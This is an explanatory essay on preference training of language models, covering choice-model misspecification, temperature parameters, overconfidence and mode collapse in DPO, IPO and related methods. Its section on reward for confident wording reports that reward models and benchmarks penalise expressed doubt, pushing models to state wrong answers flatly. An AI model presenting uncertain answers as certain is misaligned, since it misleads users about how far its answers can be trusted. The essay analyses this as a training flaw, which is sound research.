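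In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate find that an algorithm that assumes softmax choices still infers a reward with the right optimal policies under many kinds of error in that assumption, while an algorithm that assumes perfect choices tolerates no such error. The maximum-entropy model of sequential behaviour, on which CPL builds, falls in between.

Their later results are less encouraging. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the softmax model tolerates any error in the temperature, but that a wide class of models tolerates no error in the discount rate (how much less people value later rewards) or in how actions affect the environment. Suppose an algorithm infers a bonus for entering a room and a penalty for leaving it that cancel exactly at the assumed discount rate. Their size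 doesn't affect the predicted behaviour, so the algorithm could infer enormous values. If the true discount rate is slightly different, they no longer cancel, and the remainder can outweigh the real rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that none of the three standard models, including the softmax one, is robust to arbitrary small deviations in behaviour.

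These guarantees must hold for every possible error, so they can fail even if typical errors do little harm. The problems with discounting and the environment matter for robots and long conversations, but they disappear when people judge a single complete answer.

An algorithm can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, the median loss from such mistakes was zero, because the robot usually chose an equally good plan. The average loss was much higher when the robot's set of options included the best one but the person's did not, and the person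 had also considered options missing from the robot's set. In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the person's preference. Pairwise labels mostly avoid this problem because both options are on the screen, although a labeller can still overlook part of an answer.

### When is the right order enough?

Some researchers think that a false choice model does little harm in practice because training only needs to rank answers correctly. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same best answer. They assume only that labellers are right more often when two answers differ more in true reward, without specifying exactly how accuracy depends on that difference. They prove that a model that predicts the labels well enough will also rank answers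 well.

The formal guarantee is too demanding for ordinary preference data. To ensure that about 90% of pairs are in the right order, one version requires labellers to be right at least 99% of the time on nearly all pairs, and the model to agree with 99.96% of the labels. With noisy labels, even a perfect ranking would fail the second condition. The informal argument is more convincing, because some uses of the scores depend only on their order. For example, an engineer might have a chatbot write ten answers and show the user the one with the highest score.

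DPO and two-stage training also use the sizes of the gaps between scores. In the opening example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and β = 1. The readers' true scores lead to a policy that produces A 87% of the time, but the fitted scores reduce this to 55%. When all pairs are equally common, lowering β to about 0.31 restores the right policy exactly, because the fitted scores are evenly spaced like the true ones. If the data contain mostly A–B and A–C comparisons, no value of β restores it, even though the order of the fitted scores is still correct.

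Whether training preserves the order of the answers depends partly on how many people label each pair. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) examine the case in which exactly one person labels each pair of answers to a prompt. An answer's Borda count then depends only on how many comparisons it won. They prove that if the labels are consistent with a ranking, the reward model recovers it. They also prove that any answer that beats all the others gets the highest score. They suggest that this explains why training on comparisons works well despite its theoretical flaws.

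That explanation seems too generous, because when each pair has only one label, that label is weak evidence of what most people prefer. In the opening example, if an independently chosen labeller judges each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons only 51% of the time. In 19% of cases the three labels form a cycle, and all three answers get the same score.

When each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with the majority label. Training then ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. An answer that beats every other is guaranteed to come first. But in the Pell Grant example, the majority prefers not to read about the grant, so the Copeland rule would leave it out too. Xiao and colleagues want the result to respect the majority, whereas Gölz and colleagues want to maximise average benefit, and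 a method can meet one aim without meeting the other.

### Irrational choices can be informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one, provided the algorithm models the bias correctly. Flawless choices show only which option is best, but the frequency of a softmax chooser's mistakes also shows how much better it is.

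The tests used simulated people with eight kinds of bias or noise, such as optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. In small random environments, every kind except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting at which an algorithm with the correct model inferred rewards better than it could from rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever the driver's rewards were, so the algorithm could infer almost nothing about those rewards. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, so that driver's priorities were easier to infer.

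The benefit depends on having the right model. When the algorithm assumed softmax choices for people with systematic biases, its estimates were often worse than its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they have not noticed a larger one further away. Under the softmax assumption, the algorithm would infer that the small reward is worth almost as much as the large one. Assuming the right kind of bias often gave better results than assuming softmax choices, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong.

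All these people were simulated, and they demonstrated behaviour instead of comparing answers. But the same principle applies to the labels in the opening example. An algorithm that correctly modelled half of them as coin flips could subtract 25 percentage points from each win rate and double the result. That gives 88%, 88% and 98%, which correspond to gaps of 2, 2 and 4 points.

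## How does a wrong temperature produce overconfidence?

A labeller's choices determine only the ratio of scores to temperature, so an algorithm that assumes the wrong temperature misjudges how far apart the scores are.

A wrong temperature does limited harm if it is off by the same factor everywhere. Suppose the labellers' temperature is 0.5 but the algorithm assumes 1. The algorithm then attributes their consistency to strong preferences and doubles every reward gap. At β = 0.5, a one-point gap should multiply the policy's odds by 7.4, but the doubled gap multiplies them by 55. The ranking is still right, and raising β to 1 undoes the error exactly. An engineer who tunes β by trial may therefore compensate for the wrong temperature without knowing it was wrong.

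In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short clips. They removed this kind of error by rescaling the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before using them.

Temperatures that vary from pair to pair are harder to correct. Suppose answers A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0. A and C are hard to compare, with a temperature of 3, while B and C are easy to compare, with a temperature of 1. People pick A over C 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If nobody compares A with B directly, an algorithm that assumes a temperature of 1 places A one point above C and B two points above it. It ranks B first, and no choice of β will change that. (*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, from 2024, is one of several attempts to let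 the scale vary by pair.)

Differences between people can have the same effect. Suppose half the labellers prefer A to B by two points and the other half prefer B to A by three, so B is better on average. If everyone has a temperature of 1, A gets 46% of the votes. If the people who prefer B are tired and have a temperature of 4, A gets 60%. This group's votes would look the same if they were alert and preferred B by only 0.75 points, so we can't tell from the votes alone which group cares more.

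If the temperature varies only between prompts, the ranking within each prompt stays the same, but the policy favors the better response more strongly on some prompts than on others, even when the true reward gap is equal. With β = 0.5 and a true gap of two points, the policy multiplies the better response's odds by 55 on a prompt where the temperature is 1 and by 2.7 where it is 4.

### When every label agrees

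The error is more extreme when each pair has only one label, because the best-fitting gap in reward is then infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that with an infinite gap, the soft-optimal policy gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty.

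This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labels will all agree 52% of the time, and a pair with only one label will always look unanimous. In one pair out of five, that single label favours the less popular answer, and training pushes the model towards certainty that the less popular answer is better.

Training stops before the gap becomes infinite, so β still affects the result. To predict a choice with 99% confidence, DPO must shift the log-odds between the two answers by 46 at β = 0.1 and by 4.6 at β = 1. But β then controls only how far the policy moves in a given amount of training, not where it would end up.

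Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation with three answers and one label for each pair, where all the labels fit a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top answer at every β they tried. The simulated policy could adjust each answer's probability freely, but a language model uses the same parameters for many prompts. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, it can fit them all only by memorising them. The risk of overconfidence should therefore be greatest when training repeats the same data many times.

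A reward model has the same infinite optimum, but engineers usually prevent the model from reaching it. Christiano and colleagues held out part of their data and penalised large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Azar and colleagues argue that this deliberate underfitting keeps the final policy close to the reference policy, and that DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Engineers can stop DPO training early instead, but Barla and colleagues warn that the loss on held-out comparisons poorly predicts the quality of the answers a model writes.

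### A fixed target for the gap

Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a reward that cannot grow without limit. An answer's reward is g(y), the probability that people prefer it to an answer drawn at random from the source of the comparisons. The KL penalty is unchanged, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β). As in DPO, the normalising constant cancels between two answers, which leaves

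h(y,y′) = [g(y) − g(y′)]/β

where h(y,y′) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] is the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds.

If g were known, an engineer could fit this equation by least squares. Azar and colleagues prove that a single label can stand in for g(y) − g(y′), with 1 for a win by y and 0 for a loss, as long as both answers are independent draws from the same source. Each pair then counts once in each order. With the winner first, the target for h is 1/β. With the loser first, h changes sign and the target is 0. The two squared errors add up to

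(h − 1/β)² + h² = 2(h − 1/(2β))² + a constant

so the IPO loss is (h − 1/(2β))². Training aims for a shift of exactly 1/(2β), and the loss rises again if the policy overshoots.

At β = 0.1, IPO's target for a single label is to raise the log-odds of the preferred answer by 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. If 80% of people prefer an answer, IPO aims for a shift of 3 with many labels and 5 with one, while DPO aims for 13.9 with many labels and an infinite shift with one. Sampling noise still distorts IPO, but only by a limited amount.

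IPO does not require the Bradley-Terry model to be true, but its reward still depends on which answers people compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the formula to separate the effect of the mix of comparisons from that of the reference policy. If all pairs are equally common, IPO ranks answers by average win rate, as DPO does when each answer can have its own score. Azar and colleagues report an example in which DPO chose an answer with win rates of 99%, 25% and 25% in its three comparisons over one with a win rate of 75% in each. With equally common pairs, DPO's optimum would favour the second answer, so the result presumably reflects the sampling or the optimisation.

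The fixed target has drawbacks too. Chen and colleagues show that even perfect IPO training leaves a pair in the wrong order if the reference policy favours the rejected answer by more than the target, which is 5 in log-odds at β = 0.1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio of two answers' probabilities but not either probability itself, so, as with CPL, the policy can come to favour answers that nobody has judged.

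### Random answers and softened labels

Christiano and colleagues changed the choice model in another way, by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The probability of picking the first clip is then 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, where Δ is the gap in reward. They reasoned that people make some mistakes however large the gap is, whereas under the softmax rule mistakes disappear as the gap grows. Knox and colleagues note that the paper does not explain the choice of 10%, and in their own tests they fitted this lapse rate to the data.

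Label smoothing also allows for errors, but it changes the labels instead of the prediction. With 5% smoothing, the algorithm treats each pick as 95% of a vote for the chosen answer and 5% of a vote for the other. The two corrections move the inferred gap in opposite directions, even though a person who answers at random 10% of the time also picks the wrong answer 5% of the time when the gap is very large. The table shows each method's target gap in implicit reward, which is β times the shift in log-odds.

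| Labels for the more popular answer | Plain DPO | DPO with 5% smoothing | DPO with 10% random answers | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.25 | No limit | 0.45 |
| 100% | No limit | 2.94 | No limit | 0.50 |

The lapse model infers a *larger* gap because it discounts the random answers. It limits the influence of a stray label because the loss on a single pick is at most 3.0, but the gap can still grow without bound when every label agrees. Smoothing keeps the gap finite, although at β = 0.1 a gap of 2.94 still means a shift of 29 in log-odds.

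*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses a prior belief about the preference to keep the gap finite. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, one label raises the best estimate of the chosen answer's win rate from 1/2 to 2/3, a gap of 0.69. If the prior has a tenth of that weight, the estimate is 92% instead. The 2/3 estimate seems sensible after one label, at least when nothing else is known about the two answers.

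### Why strong preferences make a model fragile

Even when gaps are finite, large ones make a model's other predictions unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider a model that has learned how A compares with C and how C compares with B, and must infer how A compares with B. Suppose C beats B 2% of the time. If A beats C 98.01% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats B 50% of the time. If A beats C 99.99% of the time, the prediction is 99.5%. (The paper gives about 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

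The small change in A's win rate against C raises the gap between their scores from 3.9 to 9.2 points. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this kind of sensitivity affects every smooth model in which the choice probability depends only on the score gap and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes, so replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's would not remove it. They conclude that engineers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken the strongest preferences.

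They also trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, 99% of the labels comparing a first animal with a second favoured the first. The share favouring the second over the third varied from 0% to 100% across datasets, and no labels compared the first with the third. The trained model's stated preferences often swung from nearly 0% to nearly 100% after a modest change in the data.

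This is weak support for the theory, because Xu and Kankanhalli measured how often the model *wrote* that it preferred an animal. Even when the Bradley-Terry predictions are stable, DPO at β = 0.1 turns a 60% majority in the labels into odds of 58 to 1 in the model's output, if the starting odds are even. They also acknowledge that some of the swings happened outside the sensitive regions.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

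So far, overconfidence has meant reward gaps so large that the fitted model is nearly certain about a choice on which people would disagree. Wrong temperatures and single labels both cause such gaps directly.

Researchers also call a language model overconfident when it gives nearly all its probability to one answer. That is a fault only if someone reads the probability as the chance that the answer is correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that DPO fits the probability that people prefer one answer to another, which differs from the probability that the model writes a given answer.

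The soft-optimal policy is not supposed to be calibrated in this sense, even with the right labeller temperature. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being correct and another 40%, and writes them in those proportions. If a correct answer earns one point and β = 0.1, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, and the soft-optimal policy writes the first answer 92% of the time. Choosing the likelier answer more often earns more reward, but 92% overstates its 60% chance of being correct.

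The remaining meaning of overconfidence concerns wording. A model's output may present a wrong answer flatly, or describe it as certain, when it should have expressed doubt. This can happen even if the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

### Does preference training worsen calibration?

Early reports found that training worsened language models' calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a model that looked very miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dividing the model's log-probabilities by 2.5, which would turn a 99% probability for one of two answers into 86%, largely fixed this on several tests. That the same correction worked on all of them suggests that training had sharpened the model's probabilities fairly uniformly. The paper warns that more intensive training might cause damage that a single temperature cannot repair.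 *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also found worse calibration after training.

In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues measured the effect on newer models with 22,267 factual questions. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95% under the model. The base models each made 38 to 104 of these errors, and the tuned versions each made 560 to 2,061.

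The tuned models also gave more correct answers with high confidence, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is more informative than their number. That share was 3% to 4% for the base models, about what would be expected with good calibration, and 10% to 26% for the tuned ones.

Part of the change comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues' figures suggest that this part is about half or more, although they attribute most of the change to the models' altered weights. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors before tuning and 637 after, but the tuned model made only 108 when the researchers removed the chat format, so the format accounts for about 85% of the increase. It accounts for about half the increase in Mistral 7B and two-thirds in Qwen3 8B. The size of the increase is also uncertain, since Qwen3 8B's errors rise 35-fold in one of their comparisons and tenfold in another.

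Their most useful comparison follows one model, Tülu 3 8B, through its published training stages: imitation of example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.1% |
| After imitation | 258 | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13.5% |

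Only the DPO stage uses a model of human choice, so a wrong labeller temperature could explain at most the rise from 8.0% to 11.6%. The other stages sharpen the language model's probabilities without modelling human choice.

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of unbounded gaps by running DPO on a tuned Mistral 7B for up to ten passes over the data. The model's confident errors rose from 1,615 before this training to 1,630 after one pass and 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 43.8% after the eighth. With a version of DPO that stops widening a gap once it reaches a ceiling, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

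This is good evidence that runaway gaps are harmful when training repeats the same comparisons. They had very little effect in the first pass, where the ceiling prevented only 39 errors. Most of this model's overconfidence was there before the extra DPO began.

### What a temperature can and cannot repair

A single temperature can correct a model's probabilities only if training has sharpened all of them to a similar degree. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that the degree varies, so they predicted a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

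Changing the temperature may not repair all of the damage. Huang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. In base models, this variation separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In tuned models, it scored 0.51. Raising the temperature makes answers more varied but does not add information about which ones are wrong. The low score might exaggerate the loss, because a small sample of identical answers can hide differences in probability that a higher temperature would reveal.

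In a related result, *Forward versus Backward* (2026) found that a model flagged fewer of its own errors after DPO. When asked to verify its answers, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and 44.7% or 46.3% afterward, depending on which of two kinds of reasoning it was trained on. The paper suggests several causes, including less varied output and training pairs that mark the chosen answer as correct, but does not separate their effects.

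### Reward for confident wording

The reward explains confident wording better than the temperature does. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how a public reward model scores different ways of expressing certainty. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with a phrase signaling certainty 0.82, and statements with a phrase signaling doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model at temperature 1, a plain statement would beat a doubtful one 99.7% of the time. Plain statements also beat emphatic ones, so the penalty for expressing doubt is clearer than any reward for emphasizing certainty.

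Changing the temperature would alter the size of these gaps but not their direction. In the same paper, language models still preferred phrases of certainty to phrases of doubt at the highest sampling temperature. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also points to reward models as a possible cause of overconfidence, and reports that calibrating the reward models or their scores reduced it.

Tests scored against correct answers can create the same incentive without human labellers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Suppose a guess has a 10% chance of being right and a right answer earns one point. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of guessing over saying "I don't know" by 2.7. Doubling β reduces the factor to 1.6, which still favours guessing.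 If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the expected reward for guessing is −0.8, and at β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of saying "I don't know" over guessing by about 3,000.

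## Does a wrong temperature cause mode collapse?

Preference training can also cause mode collapse, in which a model concentrates its output on one or a few of the acceptable answers. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had a model trained with DPO write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member, and the doctor often had the same name.

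A badly chosen temperature can cause mode collapse, mainly through the policy temperature β, which engineers choose, rather than the labeller temperature τ. Models also collapse in experiments where β should make no difference.

### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. The Bradley-Terry model with τ = 1 infers a reward gap of log(7/3), or 0.85. The soft-optimal policy multiplies the odds by the exponential of the gap divided by β, so its odds of A over B are

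exp(log(7/3)/β) = (7/3)^(1/β)

At β = 1, the odds are 7 to 3, so the model writes A 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, they are about 4,800 to 1. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, where the model can write the more popular answer almost every time, even if only a slim majority prefers it. The table shows how often the soft-optimal policy writes the more popular answer.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
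|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

A wrong labeller temperature makes this worse but is rarely the main cause. If the labellers' real temperature is 0.5, the true reward gap is half as large, and the correct policy at β = 0.1 has odds of 69 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. Even with the right temperature, B would make up only 1.4% of the output.

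With a KL penalty, the soft-optimal policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but the guarantee is weak when the model would write B only about once in 4,800 answers.

### Should a model reproduce the split?

Whether odds of 4,800 to 1 are a fault depends on why the labellers disagreed. If A really is better and 30% of the labels are mistakes, a model that reproduces the split gives the worse answer 30% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept this, and note that labellers disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF. Much of this disagreement may be random error, they say, in which case a low temperature works like a majority vote.

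Even if the disagreement is a matter of taste, it is not obvious that the model should reproduce it. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A and the rest prefer B, and the model gives each user one answer without knowing their taste. If it always writes A, 70% of users get the answer they prefer, but only 58% do if it writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

The case for variety is stronger when one person reads several answers, or when the question is contested and millions of people ask it. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the vote. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the soft-optimal policy picks the leading option 99.996% of the time, so almost every user would read the same opinion.

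Sometimes people need to know how preferences are split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, whose decision might depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. If a model answered at random in the right proportions, someone would have to ask it many times to learn the split.

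### Matching the labellers

Xiao and colleagues want the model to reproduce the split in human preferences, at least on questions with no single correct answer. In the extreme failure, which they call preference collapse, the model virtually ignores minority preferences.

Setting β to 1 is not enough to prevent mode collapse, because the formula still includes the reference policy's odds. If the reference policy gives B odds of 9 to 1 over A, and 70% of people prefer A, the soft-optimal policy at β = 1 produces A only 21% of the time. This bias would persist even with a perfect reward model, and Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove it.

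They therefore work out which regulariser R(π), added to the reward, would make the best policy proportional to exp(r). At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must have the same value for every answer. If the policy matches the labellers, r equals log π plus a constant, so R must satisfy

R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

The solutions are R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The two constants don't affect the best policy, and the average of −log π is the entropy. So the only objective of this kind that matches the labellers is reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy and no reference policy.

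Without a reference policy, though, nothing keeps the model writing sensible text. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices the model has for each next token. Their practical version rewards entropy only where the reference policy's probability is above a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty elsewhere.

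The measure of success was the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers and the reward model's preferences. The new method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model.

This is weak evidence that the output became more varied. The Llama model's average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens, while its reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The measure also compares two particular strings, and Xiao and colleagues note that one long answer can be far less probable than another just because it is longer. A model can therefore give one string a much higher probability than another and still write something different every time.

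### One weight with two jobs

Slocum and colleagues attribute lost diversity to the KL penalty, which sounds odd at first, since a heavier penalty makes the policy *less* sharp. Their point is that its single weight has two jobs. The penalty can be split as

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is large when the policy generates text that is unlikely under the reference policy. Raising β to get more variety also pulls the policy closer to the reference policy.

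Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives entropy its own weight, α, and leaves β on the cross-entropy. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref^(β/α) exp(r/α), and the training loss for a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is

−log σ(α log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Setting α equal to β recovers DPO, while setting it to 1 reproduces the labellers' split when the reference policy is indifferent. At β = 0.1, however, setting α to 1 also raises the reference policy's odds to the power 0.1. If the reference policy favours a sensible sentence over a garbled one by a million to one, those odds shrink to 4 to 1, and any stronger preference for coherent text has to come from the reward.

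People can already make a trained model's answers more varied by raising its sampling temperature, which flattens the probability distribution for each token in turn, but this quickly damages long answers. A temperature of 1.5 raises a 0.1% chance of a nonsensical token to about 1%, which raises the chance of at least one in a 200-token answer from 18% to 87%. SPL instead flattens the distribution over whole answers, so the more probable of two answers stays more probable.

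Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches on a Mistral 7B model. Most of the measurements used 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of variety against three measures of quality, and in all nine combinations SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature. In six of them, SPL also beat DPO with filters that discard unlikely tokens.

They then tested whether variety helps with mathematics when a model can try many times. The table shows how often at least one attempt was correct on two problem sets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (harder).

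| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, hard | 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, medium | 128 | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

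Variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts, because the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^128, where p is the success rate per attempt. Raising p from 0.5% to 1% lifts that chance from 47% to 72%, whereas cutting p from 30% to 20% on an easier problem barely changes it. DPO also wasted attempts, since 30% to 40% of its final solutions repeated earlier ones.

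The best SPL setting differs between GSM8K and MATH. Each set had only 200 problems across all difficulty levels, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. With an added filter that removes unlikely tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard MATH problems.

These experiments show that temperature affects variety, because the data and the starting model stayed the same while α changed. They provide little evidence about reproducing the labellers' split. At β = 0.1 and α/β = 1.1, a 70% majority still produces odds of 2,200 to 1, so the useful settings are far from proportional.

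Calibration on multiple-choice questions also improved. DPO made the model's probabilities less accurate, but raising α soon made them more accurate than before preference training, with little change in the number of correct answers.

### When the target itself lacks variety

Mode collapse also affects reinforcement learning that uses no human labels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective is often the cause, because even perfect training would produce a concentrated policy. As with DPO, that policy's log-odds between two answers equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β.

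At β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by about 10⁴³. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, engineers now usually choose a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty.

Rewards are often equal in this kind of training, because a program gives every correct answer one point and every wrong answer zero. The reward term then cancels between any two correct answers, so the best policy keeps their odds the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. If the reference policy favours one correct method by 15 to 1, so does the best policy.

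When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, which answer is more likely depends on β. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the better answer had a reward of 1 and the other 0.75, but the reference policy favoured the other by 1.9 in log-odds. The two are equally likely only when β is the reward difference divided by 1.9, or about 0.13. Another pair would need a different β, so adjusting β alone cannot make all good answers equally likely.

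GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer and finds the good answer z that the reference policy considers most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

R(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Substituting this into the formula for the best policy cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers become equally probable. In the 15-to-1 example at β = 0.1, the rarer method receives 1.27 points instead of 1.

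The method ignores differences in quality above the threshold. It also counts each paraphrase of an answer separately, so Debreu's objection about near-duplicates applies, and a good answer with many paraphrases gets a larger share.

On creative prompts, results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model were mixed. The model gave an average of 4.01 distinct answers before training, 3.88 after training with a standard algorithm and 4.14 after MARA with the usual KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. The average rose to 4.62 after MARA with the KL divergence reversed. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192 under standard training, and MARA did not restore it.

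*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes more of the collapse to the direction of the KL penalty. But GX-Chen and colleagues argue that either direction can have a concentrated solution, and that the strength of the penalty matters more. Direction still makes a large difference in the opening example. At β = 0.1, a 70% majority becomes odds of 4,800 to 1, or 17 to 1 if the direction is reversed. When correct answers have equal rewards, though, neither direction changes the odds between them.

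### Labellers who prefer the familiar

The labels may favour conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tended to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even between answers matched for correctness. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly describes mode collapse as a problem with the data as well as the algorithm.

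Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus κ log π_ref, where κ is the strength of the bias. The soft-optimal policy is then proportional to

π_ref^(1 + κ/β) exp(quality/β)

If two answers are equally good but the reference policy is three times as likely to produce one of them, then with κ = 0.1 the bias adds 0.11 points to the more likely answer's score, and that answer wins only 53% of the votes. At β = 0.1, the policy's odds in favour of that answer rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and at β = 0.01 they reach about 177,000:1. Collecting more labels would make the estimates of the biased scores more precise without removing the bias.

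In this example, variety is lost only when the bias is present and β is small. Without the bias, the odds would stay at 3 to 1 at every β, and with a large β the bias would hardly matter. The comparison of equally correct answers is evidence that the bias exists, but it does not measure how much of the collapse in real models the bias causes. To find out, researchers would have to train models at the same β on labels with and without the bias.

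### When training misses its target

GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest experiment is the best evidence that something besides temperature and labels is involved. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random number, either 1 or 2, and a program gave one point for either. The best policy should keep the starting model's odds between the two numbers. Yet all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward ended up producing only one of the numbers, even though β varied by a factor of 30 or more.

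Most of those runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the starting model, so the rest must have settled on 2. Settling on 2 is never optimal under the objective, because the best policy cannot favour the number that was less likely under the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues present the experiment as a test of their theory about the objective, but the runs that settled on 2 seem to result from the training process.

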